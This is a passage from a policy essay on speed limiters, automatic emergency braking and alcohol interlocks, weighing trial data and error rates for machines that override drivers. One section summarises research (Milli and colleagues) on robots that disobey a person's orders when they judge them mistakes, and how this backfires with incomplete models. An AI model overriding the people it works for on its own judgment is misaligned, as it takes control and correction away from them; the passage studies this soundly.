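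Perrett and Stevens, whose work Carsten and Tate discuss, reached a much lower estimate by counting only accidents they identified as related to speed and assuming that ISA would prevent about half of them. Even with adjustable limits, they estimated that ISA would prevent 16% of injury accidents, compared with Carsten and Tate's 36%. Carsten and Tate respond that speed plays some part in every accident. This is plausible, since a driver who pulls out without looking still does less damage at a lower speed, but much of the predicted benefit depends on this claim.

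### What drivers did

In *ISA-UK Intelligent Speed Adaptation Final Report*, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) tested a soft limit on real roads. They lent 79 drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire a converted car for about six months each. For the first month, the car only recorded their driving. For the next four, it held them to the speed limit by reducing the throttle and, if necessary, braking, unless they pressed a button on the steering wheel or floored the accelerator. In the final month, the limiter was off again.

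Speeding fell sharply on most kinds of road while the limiter was on, and speeds below the limit hardly changed. Once it was off, the drivers as a group sped as much as before. According to *Understanding intentions to override Intelligent Speed Assistance prior to widespread availability* (Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues, 2021), the drivers overrode the limiter on 16% of the distance they drove on 70 mph roads, 13% in 20 mph zones and 7 to 8% on roads with limits from 30 to 50 mph. Young drivers, men and people who had said beforehand they intended to speed overrode it most, so the limiter was least effective for the drivers who needed it most.

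Nobody in this trial drove with a hard limit. Carsten and colleagues estimated its effect from the periods when drivers did not override the soft limit, and the effect of advisory ISA partly from a French trial. They then used published models of speed and crash risk to predict how many injury crashes each system would prevent if every vehicle had it. The table gives the results from their preferred models.

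| Speed limit | Advisory ISA | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 4% | 35% | 63% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | Less than 1% | 15% | 40% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 1% | 25% | 51% |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 4% | 16% | 28% |
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| 70 mph (113 km/h) | 4% | 9% | 18% |

Other models' estimates of the hard limit's effect on 30 mph roads range from 34 to 64%. Tate and Carsten (2008) concede in *Implementation Scenarios* that drivers probably left the limiter on more when traffic was keeping them slow anyway. They think that this leads to an underestimate of a true hard limit's effect. It could also lead to an overestimate, because traffic may have caused some of the low speeds attributed to the limiter.

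The ethicists also claim that hard limits prevent between three and ten times as many accidents as warnings. In Carsten and Tate's earlier model, the ratio was about two. In the table, it is under two on 60 mph roads and over a hundred on 30 mph roads, where the predicted effect of warnings is close to zero. A single ratio for all roads is therefore not very informative, although hard limits prevent more accidents than warnings in every estimate.

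Tate and Carsten also compared two futures for Britain between 2010 and 2070. If buyers chose whether to have ISA, fatal accidents would fall by 10%, or about 15,400 over the period. If the authorities promoted soft limits in new vehicles and turned them into hard limits in 2045, fatal accidents would fall by 26%, or about 43,300.

In both futures the predicted benefits outweighed the costs. Neither calculation included drivers' lost time, because Britain's transport department treats time saved by speeding as an illegal gain. Leaving it out is reasonable if the limits are right, but it ignores a real loss for anyone who thinks many limits are too low.

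New York City has since tested a stricter device on working vehicles, from sedans to school buses. Drivers can't switch it off, but a button suspends it for 15 seconds in an emergency. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles with their own earlier records and with similar vehicles that had no limiter. Time spent more than 11 mph (18 km/h) above the limit fell by 64%. The reduction was about 50% on local roads with a 25 mph limit and 82% on 50 mph roads. The reduction was similar in a separate group of 130 vehicles whose drivers habitually sped.

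These results cover only severe speeding, so driving 33 mph in a 25 mph zone doesn't count as speeding in the main figure. The device stops the vehicle from accelerating beyond a set margin above the limit but can't brake, so a driver coasting downhill may still go too fast. However, the vehicles were doing ordinary city work, and the city decided to continue because of the results. DCAS (2024), the department that runs the fleet, announced that it would extend the system from about 500 vehicles to 2,100.

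Reports on private drivers in 2026 are less encouraging. The figure in Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) covers safety technology in general, so the share who switch off ISA may be higher or lower. In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* ("Electronic speed guard. To save lives, it must win trust", 2026) describes drivers who would rather silence the speed warnings that European law requires.

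### Whether something else would work better

The ethicists compare limiters mainly with police checks, cameras, speed bumps and driver education. They point out that people still speed despite all of these, and British figures support this. Jervis reports in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* that the authorities caught more than 270,000 people in a year doing over 40 mph in 30 mph zones. Each of them had driven past other people at that speed before being caught. Campaigners want technology to stop repeat offenders, and some American jurisdictions have begun to order limiters for them.

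Every car could instead have a fixed speed limiter, like a lorry's but set at, say, 130 km/h. This would be simpler than intelligent speed assistance (ISA), but it would do nothing to prevent speeding in towns, where speeding is most dangerous.

A soft limit is a more serious alternative. By the British estimates, on 30 mph roads it would prevent less than half as many injury crashes as a hard limit, largely because drivers can override it whenever they like. On those roads, a hard limit meets the condition that nothing else works better, at least if the alternative is a soft limit as easy to override as the British one. New York's device is much harder to evade, and nobody has tested it against a hard limit.

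### Accelerating out of danger

Suppose a driver passing a lorry sees a car coming the other way. A hard speed limiter would prevent the driver from accelerating past the limit to get back into lane. A lorry driver in Ontario took a version of this objection to court.

The ethicists reply that nearly every safety measure brings some new danger. A badly fastened life jacket can suffocate a ferry passenger, but ferries should still carry life jackets. Smids adds that drivers should accept some extra risk to themselves to reduce the risk they impose on others. This answers drivers' worries about their own safety, but not the objection that a limiter could also make overtaking more dangerous for people in oncoming cars.

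Jamson, Chorlton and Carsten (2012), in *Could Intelligent Speed Adaptation make overtaking unsafe?*, put 26 drivers in a simulator on a rural road with a 60 mph limit. The drivers followed a slow car and occasionally reached a short overtaking lane. When a limiter stopped them from exceeding the speed limit, they tried to overtake 35% less often, and successful attempts fell by 59%. They also pulled out and cut back in more sharply, took about 20% longer to overtake, and gave up partway more often, although this was rare. They entered the hatched area at the end of the lane no more often than without the limiter, but stayed there about a second longer.

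When the drivers had a soft limit instead, they switched it off in about 70% of the overtaking situations and drove much as they would have without it. They rated the hard limit as both more useful and more frustrating.

A hard limit therefore seems to make overtaking rarer and each attempt somewhat worse. The simulator can't show which effect matters more, because the special lane protected drivers from oncoming traffic and they had little time to get used to the limiter. With practice, they might learn to stay behind the slow car. Jamson and colleagues suggest combining a hard limit with a system that helps drivers judge gaps.

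Another solution is to let drivers override the limiter on roads with a 60 mph limit. Overtaking into oncoming traffic is mainly a problem on rural roads, which often have this limit in Britain. The British crash estimates are that a hard limit would prevent 14% of injury crashes on 60 mph roads and a soft limit 12%, so a limiter that drivers can override would prevent almost as many crashes there. On 30 mph roads, where drivers seldom need to overtake at speed, the difference is 25 percentage points.

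### Speeding in an emergency

A driver may also have reason to speed when taking a badly injured child to hospital or trying to outrun a fire. Reed, Leiman and colleagues argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021) that strict obedience to traffic rules is not always the safest course. They discuss self-driving vehicles, with speeding as one of two test cases, but their reasons also apply to limiters. No list of rules can cover every situation, and traffic law relies on drivers' discretion. It requires them to take "due care", and they may sensibly go through a red light to let an ambulance past.

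Reed and colleagues want public bodies, advised by citizens, to set goals that the software in automated vehicles would use to compare the risk of obeying a rule with the risk of breaking it. A speed limiter can't make that comparison because it has data only on the car's speed and the local limit, not on a fire behind the car. The driver can see the fire, which is a reason to let the driver decide.

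But drivers also want to arrive quickly, which may bias their judgement of what counts as an emergency. Rowe and colleagues asked 22 drivers what would make them more or less likely to override ISA. Fifteen mentioned emergencies and 14 mentioned running late. In the main survey of 121 people, one group of beliefs was about keeping control of the car and avoiding accidents, and another was about getting there faster and enjoying the speed. Only six of the 121 regularly drove a car with ISA, so these beliefs are mostly expectations.

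Speeding is justified in an emergency if it prevents more harm than it risks and no safer option will do. The parent's case is weaker than it looks. Driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 over 10 km of town roads saves at most about three and a half minutes, and a frightened driver with no siren or special training endangers everyone along the way. Most people would forgive the parent, but that doesn't mean they would want cars to let everyone do the same. The family fleeing a fire on an empty road has a much better case, because their speed endangers nobody else and may save their lives. A limiter with no exceptions would slow them down for no benefit. Such cases are surely rare, but serious enough that the law should provide for them.

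### Wrong speed limits

Carsten and Tate expected the reliability of ISA to approach 100%. Their prototype located itself by satellite on a digital map, and its navigation never failed in three months of road trials. Cars on sale today have been less reliable. Hyde (2026), in *Speed limit warning fail*, reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, found that one model, the MG ZS, displayed the wrong limit one time in four. Thatcham wants ISA testing reformed, according to Salisbury (2026), in *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*.

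When advisory ISA misreads a speed limit, it annoys the driver, and Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that false alarms make drivers less willing to accept assistance systems. With a hard limit, a car that reads 50 as 70 lets the driver speed as easily as any other car would, but one that reads 70 as 50 prevents a lawful use of the car, and the ethicists' principle does not permit that restriction.

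Reading a speed limit as lower than it is can also be dangerous. A car on a motorway might pick up the 50 sign on an exit road and slow down in front of a lorry. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which other road users ran into the back of automated vehicles 4.8 times as often as they did human-driven ones, probably because the automated vehicles stopped where nobody expected it. A limiter that braked for a sign on another road would surprise following drivers in much the same way.

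This is an argument against imposing hard limits with the equipment that some cars now have, not against hard limits in general. A regulator could let the hard limit operate only where the camera and the map show the same speed limit, with a warning everywhere else. Drivers would lose some protection on badly mapped roads, and road authorities would have a good reason to keep their maps up to date.

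### Moral agency and the slippery slope

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword objects to techno-regulation, which enforces a rule through design so that breaking it is difficult or impossible. He thinks people stop choosing to do right when they have no alternative, and so stop taking an active part in a moral community. By this reasoning, slowing down near a playground is admirable when the driver does it out of concern for the children, but not when the car can't go any faster.

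Smids accepts that a hard limit takes away some opportunities for self-restraint but thinks the loss is defensible. Drivers still decide whether to tailgate, look at their phones or drive below the limit when children are nearby. The ethicists add that it would be indecent to protect a small part of drivers' moral agency if thousands of people would die as a result. They also think Brownsword's argument would justify too much. If every chance to do wrong made us better moral agents, we would have a reason to build cars that could smash through the barriers around pedestrian streets.

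Brownsword could answer that he doesn't want more temptations, only fewer machines that remove the ones we have. His worry is more convincing about a whole life lived among such machines than about one device. The British trial gives some evidence on whether a single device weakens self-restraint. After four months with a soft limit, the drivers sped about as much as they had before, so the limiter seems neither to have weakened their self-restraint nor to have strengthened it. Rowe and colleagues cite a study by Chorlton and Conner in which drivers' intentions to speed were weaker after an ISA trial, but people don't always drive as they intend to. Four months with a limiter that drivers could override can't show what decades with a hard limit would do. Still, the benefit of moral agency goes to the driver, while the driver's lapses can injure pedestrians.

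Brownsword also fears that limiters are a first step towards a state that uses technology to control its citizens' behaviour in detail. The ethicists call this speculative. States already regulate the design of many products, and nobody thinks that traffic barriers lead to dictatorship. Smids likewise denies that accepting ISA commits anyone to accepting similar technologies. The Principle of Required Prohibition partly supports him, because it covers only illegal harm to others and protects lawful uses, so it could not justify, for example, a fridge that locks at midnight to protect its owner's health.

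However, the principle leaves out privacy, where the risk of a slippery slope may be greatest. A limiter has to determine where the car is. In the design that Carsten and Tate describe, the car compares its satellite position with an on-board map, so it doesn't need to report where it has been. A system that reports every trip to the authorities could enforce the same limit, but a government might use the records for other purposes. A law that requires limiters could forbid such reporting.

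### Being able to break the law

Timo Rademacher and some other legal scholars hold that people should remain able to break a law, even one they ought to obey. One reason is that legislators make mistakes, which disobedience can expose. Another is that people can contest a rule in court by breaking it, which they can't do if breaking it is physically impossible. Fred Hill, the motorcyclist who kept riding without a helmet, could protest only because his motorcycle would start without one.

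Breaking speed limits is a poor example of this kind of protest. Hill mainly endangered himself, while a driver who speeds through a village to make a point endangers the villagers. That driver could write to the council instead. The ethicists point out that if the limits are too low, the state can raise them and still require limiters.

Authorities also learn from drivers who speed. American engineers have often set limits partly by measuring how fast most drivers choose to go on a road. If limiters kept every car to 50, the measurements would show only that the limiters worked. The authorities would need other ways to find out which limits make no sense, such as complaints from drivers or trials with a higher limit.

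The police also have discretion and, as Reed and colleagues note, often give only a warning for a minor breach. A hard limit at exactly 50 km/h would remove that tolerance, though a regulator could restore it by setting the limiter a few km/h higher. New York's device already leaves such a margin.

The claim therefore gives little support to a general freedom to speed, and more to a narrower freedom for drivers who have a good reason to break the limit and are willing to answer for it afterwards.

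### A timed override

New York's button lets a driver exceed the limit for 15 seconds before the limit returns by itself. A driver who has pushed past a European soft limit, by contrast, can go on speeding for a long time.

Fifteen seconds is enough for most overtaking. At the speeds in Jamson and colleagues' simulator, a car at the limit gains about 7.5 metres a second on the car ahead, or more than 110 metres in 15 seconds, and a car above the limit gains more. The button also helps when the car misreads a sign and the driver needs to speed up at once. It is much less useful on a long drive to hospital. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 290 metres in 15 seconds, so the parent would have to press the button more than thirty times in 10 km.

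Carsten and Tate mention a related design that lets the driver exceed the limit only a certain number of times in a given period or over a given length of road. Rationing would discourage people from using the override out of habit, but it would also block the override for the family fleeing the fire if they had already used up their ration. Recording each use therefore seems better than refusing it. Drivers could then exceed the limit and explain why afterwards, as they can under ordinary traffic law.

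Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that New York City employees used the override to deactivate the limiter hundreds of times during the first four months, when 50 cars had it. Even 900 times would be fewer than five per car per month. If most of those were for good reasons, the override reduced safety very little.

However, these drivers were at work, in cars whose limiters their employer managed. Private owners have no fleet manager to ask why they overrode the limiter. Someone else would have to check the override records, perhaps an insurer or the police after a crash, which raises the privacy concern again. One compromise would be to keep the record in the car and let investigators read it only after a crash or a speeding offence.

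The override also works for a driver who is drunk or angry. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds, enough to cross a village. In built-up areas, a regulator could cap the override at, say, 20 km/h above the limit. In a 50 km/h zone, that cap would still let a parent drive to hospital at 70 km/h but would prevent anyone from using the override to reach 100 km/h.

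## Error rates and the decision to intervene

Automated safety systems exist because people make mistakes, but the systems make mistakes too. Whether a machine should intervene depends on how often it and the person are each wrong, and on how much harm their mistakes do. A speed limiter that misreads a sign usually delays the driver by a few minutes. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because its sensors have mistaken a bridge for a lorry can cause a crash, and an alcohol interlock that stops a sober nurse from driving to work may leave a hospital ward short of staff.

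### A rule for intervening

Suppose a car's sensors indicate that it is about to hit something. Let p be the probability that the danger is real and L the loss if the collision happens. In a real emergency, if the car does nothing, the driver still avoids the collision with probability h, so the expected loss is (1 − h)L. If the car intervenes, there is still a probability m of harm, because the braking may come too late or cause a different crash. Assuming for simplicity that this harm is also L, the expected loss is mL, and the gain from intervening is (1 − h − m)L.

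If there is no danger, intervening gains nothing and costs c, which covers fright, delay and the risk that someone runs into the back of the car. Overriding a person may also be a cost in itself, a, whether or not the danger was real. The car should intervene when the expected gain is larger than the expected costs:

p(1 − h − m)L > (1 − p)c + a

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of danger at which intervening is worthwhile:

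p > (c + a) / ((1 − h − m)L + c)

In an invented example, a car is approaching a stationary queue, and a collision would cost €50,000 in injuries and damage. The driver has a 50% chance of braking in time, and automatic braking has an 80% chance of preventing the harm. The expected gain from automatic braking in a real emergency is therefore 0.3 × €50,000, or €15,000. Needless braking has a 2% chance of causing a €25,000 collision from behind, so c is €500. Few drivers about to hit a queue would mind the help, so a is only €20. The threshold is (500 + 20) / (15,000 + 500), or about 3.4%. Automatic braking would be worthwhile even if the car braked needlessly 28 times for each real emergency.

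The threshold depends on the driver and the traffic. With an attentive driver who would brake in time three times out of four, it rises to 17%. If the driver would brake in time four times out of five, the gain disappears and the car should not brake however certain the danger is. With the original driver but a lorry close behind, c might be €5,000, and the threshold would be 25%.

Waiting strengthens the case for braking in a real emergency, because the car's sensors collect more evidence and the driver runs out of time to react. But it also leaves less room to stop, so m rises. Emergency braking systems therefore brake late, but they can't wait much longer because the room to stop keeps shrinking.

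### Warning or acting

A false warning does less harm than unnecessary automatic braking, but a warning works only if the driver responds. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to compare the two, and challenges the common design principle that the human must always have final authority over the automation.

In the braking example, the car ahead slows sharply. The computer intervenes only if it judges that the situation is unsafe and then that the driver isn't braking. Either judgement can be wrong, and in the model the two errors are independent. A warning prevents the accident if the computer detects the danger and notices that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then reacts. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of success. If they are, say, 95%, 99% and 70%, the warning succeeds 66% of the time.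 Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's reaction, so it succeeds 94% of the time.

In safe traffic, a car's computer is as likely to brake needlessly as to warn needlessly, because the same misjudgement causes both errors. Needless braking is worse because another car may hit the braking car from behind. If the driver is already braking and the computer fails to detect it, the car only brakes harder than the driver expected.

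Lane changes are more difficult because the computer has to infer the driver's intention, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Inferring this is much less reliable than detecting a foot on the brake. If the computer then detects a faster car approaching in the next lane, it might warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (a soft limit) or ignore the steering for a while (a hard limit). The hard limit prevents the most accidents. All three are equally likely to be wrong when the lane is actually clear, but only the hard limit makes a safe lane change impossible.

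Inagaki and Sheridan add that no single alarm threshold suits everyone, because drivers differ in skill and in how they judge risk. Waiting for more data would reduce the errors, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

They conclude that machines must sometimes take authority without being asked. Their model supports this when the driver has missed a real danger. However, it calculates error rates separately for safe and unsafe situations, without considering how often each situation occurs or how serious the errors are. Without that information, they can't show that the accidents prevented outweigh the needless braking.

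Earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues, in which the computer made no mistakes, suggest that a also varies. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept the hard limit on lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do and resent one that stops them from doing what they want. This fits the difference between blocking an input and blocking an intention. A stiff steering wheel, which the driver could overpower, would lower a but would not prevent some accidents.

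### Machines that misjudge what people want

So far, the car has known what its driver would count as a loss. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to work this out from a person's orders. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a car might include travel time, comfort and distance from cyclists. Only the person knows the weights. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and serious mistakes are rarer than small ones. The robot can obey every order, or it can estimate the weights from all the orders so far and take the action with the highest estimated value.

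Milli and colleagues prove that if a person makes mistakes, a robot that ideally uses the evidence in that person's orders does better on average than one that always obeys, which requires it to disobey sometimes. For example, if a driver has given cyclists plenty of room a hundred times and then steers towards one, the last command is probably a slip. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly.

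These results assume that the robot's model includes the right features. When Milli and colleagues left some out in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always followed orders. An order that serves a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. For instance, a driver may swing wide around a puddle to avoid soaking someone on the pavement, but a robot whose model contains only travel time and collision risk would treat this as poor steering. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still eventually outperformed one that always followed orders.

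They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders while calculating what it would have done if each had been the only order it had ever received. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with a sound model should nearly always choose the action it was ordered to take. If its choices often differ from the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the long-run performance of the others.

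They advise making machines err on the side of obedience until the models improve. This is sensible for interventions that protect only the driver, but it applies less well to those that protect other people, because in this model the robot and the person have the same goal and nobody else is affected. A driver who orders the car to do 90 km/h through a village may want exactly that, and an ideal robot of this kind would comply. Emergencies are also too rare for a car to learn much about what a particular driver wants in them.

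### Stopping drunk drivers

Whether a sensor that classifies 99.9% of drivers correctly is accurate enough to decide who may drive depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of checked drivers who are drunk.

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains why the regulator has not yet issued a rule, which Congress ordered in 2021, requiring such technology in new cars. The system would have to detect impairment without the driver doing anything, such as blowing into a tube, and then prevent or limit driving. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. A device that classified 99.9% of both sober and impaired drivers correctly would produce these results:

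| | Trips a year | Stopped | Allowed to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober driver | 226.9 billion | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Impaired driver | 127 million | 126.9 million | 127,000 |

The device would stop about 354 million trips, but only 36% of those stops would be right. The rest would be stops of sober drivers, because sober trips are so much more common. For 90% of the stops to be right, the device could stop no more than about 14 million sober trips, which means it would have to let about 99.994% of sober trips through.

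This calculation assumes one check per trip and combines a trip estimate for 2022 with an impairment estimate for 2020. If impaired trips were three times as common as estimated, 63% of the stops would be correct. NHTSA estimates that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both wrongful stops and missed drunk drivers. That is well below 227 million. NHTSA does not show its calculation, so it is unclear whether it assumed fewer checks or defined accuracy differently.

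A second test could prevent most wrongful stops if errors were random, but it would help less if the same drivers tended to fail each time. With random errors, only one in a thousand wrongly stopped drivers would fail again, and wrongful stops would drop from 227 million to 227,000. But some of the systems that NHTSA describes infer impairment from eye movements, facial features or swerving, and someone with a tremor or a drooping eyelid might fail every morning. If half of the wrongly stopped drivers failed the second test too, there would still be 113 million wrongful stops, and only 53% of all stops would be correct.

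Even a device that is right in only 36% of its stops might be acceptable if wrongful stops cost little. NHTSA reports that 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, and it values the deaths attributable to alcohol at about $165 billion. Spread over 127 million episodes of impaired driving, that is about $1,300 per trip. A device that prevented nearly all of those trips would break even at about $730 per wrongful stop, leaving aside the price of the equipment. If half of the drunk drivers found another car, the break-even cost would fall to about $360, which is surely still more than most wrongful stops would cost.

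Some cases are much worse than the average, however, such as a sober person who can't drive away from a violent partner. Licensed drivers in the country would also each be wrongly stopped about once a year on average, which people might not tolerate even if the total benefits were larger.

The equipment for detecting drunk drivers isn't ready. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9% accuracy, and no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Errors are especially common near the limit, where a small inaccuracy in measurement changes the result. NHTSA has not decided how accurate a system must be. It notes that stopping a car in its lane mid-trip could be dangerous, so m is much larger then than when the car is parked.

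Court-ordered interlocks are fitted for drivers who are more likely to be over the limit. Suppose that people with a drink-driving conviction are over the limit on one in fifty of their attempts to start the car. With the same 99.9% accuracy, about 95% of the stops would be correct. A device could therefore be accurate enough for convicted drivers but not for everyone else.

### Crashes prevented and needless braking

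For *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 American states. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 55% for crashes with at least moderate injuries but only 42% for crashes with serious or fatal ones, perhaps because the worst crashes often involve very high speeds. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found that the overall reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

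Braking for pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles has been much less effective, reducing crashes that injured them by 8.5%, with a margin of error from about 4 to 13%.

These figures combine the effects of braking and warning, since every vehicle with AEB also had a collision warning. Lane systems offer a rough comparison. Cars that only warned drivers about drifting out of their lane had no statistically significant reduction in crashes where a single vehicle left the road, while cars that also steered back into the lane had about 5% fewer of these crashes. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's claim that acting prevents more accidents than warning, although the difference is small and many drivers switch lane systems off.

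PARTS did not know how far each car had been driven, so it used the number of times other drivers hit the cars from behind to measure their exposure to traffic. This assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car is hit from behind, but a car that brakes needlessly may be hit more often. The method would count those extra crashes as exposure, which would hide a harm caused by AEB and make the system look more effective than it is. The distortion is probably modest. If AEB made a car 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS also cites comparisons with mileage data that support its method.

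There is less evidence on needless braking, because the police rarely hear about it unless someone hits the car. According to the consultancy IHS Markit, Toyota, Subaru, Ford, Honda and GM have all recalled vehicles in the United States to fix unexpected braking. In a year-long field test of crash avoidance systems in lorries, NHTSA followed 169 drivers over more than 3 million miles (4.8 million km) and found no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems are meant to prevent. The most urgent alerts and interventions mostly came when the driver needed to act. City buses may be a harder case. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, warn that false alarms can cause harsh braking and make people less willing to accept the system. The cost c is also higher on a bus, where passengers may be standing.

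*Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) reports a plausible objection to the coming American rule. The rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), requires a car to avoid a stopped vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without the driver's help. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 8 metres from 40 km/h. It must therefore start braking about 1.4 seconds before the collision would happen at the higher speed, compared with about 0.7 seconds at the lower speed. When the car must brake earlier, the danger is less certain and the driver is more likely to be about to react.

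The rule also has a test for false braking. One test object is a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, a known source of error, and the car must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the driver's own braking. But the test conditions exclude bridges and overhead signs, so a car could pass and still brake for those.

### A car that overrides its driver

In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues studied how 24 people reacted to being overridden in a driving simulator at Bosch, the German car parts supplier. Each person drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the driver set off, and the simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, the researchers asked drivers to take a photograph and write a message on their phones so that they would miss a sign. The car then braked hard and made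 the turn for them. Half of the participants heard beeps during the interventions, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 said they would want such a system in their own car, while the other thought he had the situation under control. Some people liked that the automatic turn kept them on the right route, but others disliked the feeling of an emergency or worried about losing their driving skills. Many tried to counteract the turn by steering, braking or accelerating, even though the car was taking them where they wanted to go. People can evidently resist an override that serves their intention if they don't understand what the car is doing. Participants generally preferred the spoken explanation, although one driver told the car that it was lying.

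Most drivers kept their foot on the accelerator during the emergency braking, probably because they were too surprised to lift it. A system that let any pressure on the accelerator override it would have cancelled the braking that prevented the crash. This supports requiring a more deliberate action, such as flooring the pedal, to override automatic emergency braking.

All but one of the participants wanted a warning before the car took over, but in a sudden emergency there may be no time for one. When the researchers later asked about trust and responsibility in general terms, only eight were willing to hand over control in critical situations, while ten were undecided and six preferred to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues see this as a sign that people's views are unsettled. People may also want a car to prevent a particular crash without giving it general responsibility for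 emergencies.

The participants came from Bosch and a nearby university, and all but one said they had a high affinity for technology, so other drivers may be less willing to accept the system. The car also never braked by mistake. Fourteen participants said they would stop using such a system if it behaved erratically and lost their trust, and only two said they would continue. The rule for intervening leaves out this reaction. Under that rule, 28 needless stops for every real emergency might be acceptable, but most drivers would have switched the system off long before the emergency came.

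### Who sets the cost of an override

Manufacturers rarely state a value for a, but any threshold they choose implies one. In the queue example, a company whose cars brake only when the chance of danger exceeds 10% behaves as if overriding the driver cost €1,050 instead of €20. Buyers can't tell whether the company believes the higher figure or simply expects more complaints about needless braking than lawsuits about crashes.

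Drivers are best placed to decide how much being overridden should count against an intervention when only their own safety is at stake, but not when other people are in danger. A driver who gave it a very high weight could turn off the protection of every pedestrian in their path. A public authority should decide when others are at risk, and it already does so in part through testing. Tests that require a car to brake lower the threshold for intervening, and tests for false braking raise it.

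Regulators put a money value on lives (NHTSA uses about $14.1 million per death), but it is less clear that autonomy has a price. They could ask what drivers would pay to avoid a restriction, but rich people would pay more than poor people, even though their autonomy isn't worth more. The amount would also depend on what the machine blocks, since blocking a slip of the foot matters less than blocking a choice based on the driver's settled values.

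A deeper objection, which Feinberg would share, is that if the penalty for interfering, a, is finite, a large enough benefit justifies any interference. Setting a to infinity would avoid this, but it would also prevent a car from braking for a driver who had not seen a wall.

It seems better to decide first whether a type of override is permissible, and to weigh error rates and harms only if it is. Emergency braking for an inattentive driver is clearly permissible, and so is stopping a drunk one. In these cases, the harm assigned to a mistaken override can be modest, covering annoyance and loss of control. Preventing a sober adult from taking a considered risk alone on a private track would need a different justification, which a lower error rate could not provide.

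### Fixing priorities in advance

Another approach is to decide, before the car is on the road, which values take priority in which circumstances. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) proposes this for automated vehicles. Engineers already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated system can drive safely. The paper proposes adding a ranking of the goals the vehicle may trade against one another in those conditions, and rules for when it must hand the decision to someone else.

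In one example, a vehicle on a motorway in normal traffic may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow on its own. The driver has agreed to trips that take up to 20% longer. If the vehicle calculates with 85% confidence that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it calculates with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control to the driver. If nobody takes over in time, it carries out a fallback manoeuvre that its designers chose beforehand.

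Developers would simulate situations in which goals conflict and show them to the people affected to find out which goals they would put first. Cyclists might explain that a legal overtake still frightens them when the road is wet and the car splashes them. The developers could then make the vehicle leave more room on wet roads.

With this approach, nobody has to express autonomy in euros. The driver's 20% is decided in advance, and the public can discuss the ranking before a vehicle acts on it. A limiter that is hard in towns and soft on rural roads would apply the same idea to speed. But the method still needs error rates. Someone has to choose 85% or 70% confidence, and that choice determines how often the vehicle asks the driver needlessly and how often it fails to ask when it should. Rakow and colleagues report no road trial and leave open how to tell whether a vehicle has upheld a value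 well enough.

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, objects to fixed rules because they give a machine no guidance in situations its programmers did not foresee. He proposes fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, so that the reasons for taking over from a driver can grow stronger or weaker as the sensor readings change. This would avoid a sudden switch when a car crosses the boundary between two sets of conditions. It would also make the car's behaviour harder to predict, and a driver who wanted to contest an override would have no clear rule to cite.

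Handing a decision back to a person works only if that person has time to make it. A driver can choose between a longer route and higher emissions while the car keeps going. When a child steps off the kerb a second ahead, the car brakes or doesn't according to a threshold that someone chose beforehand.

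## Final authority in aircraft and trains

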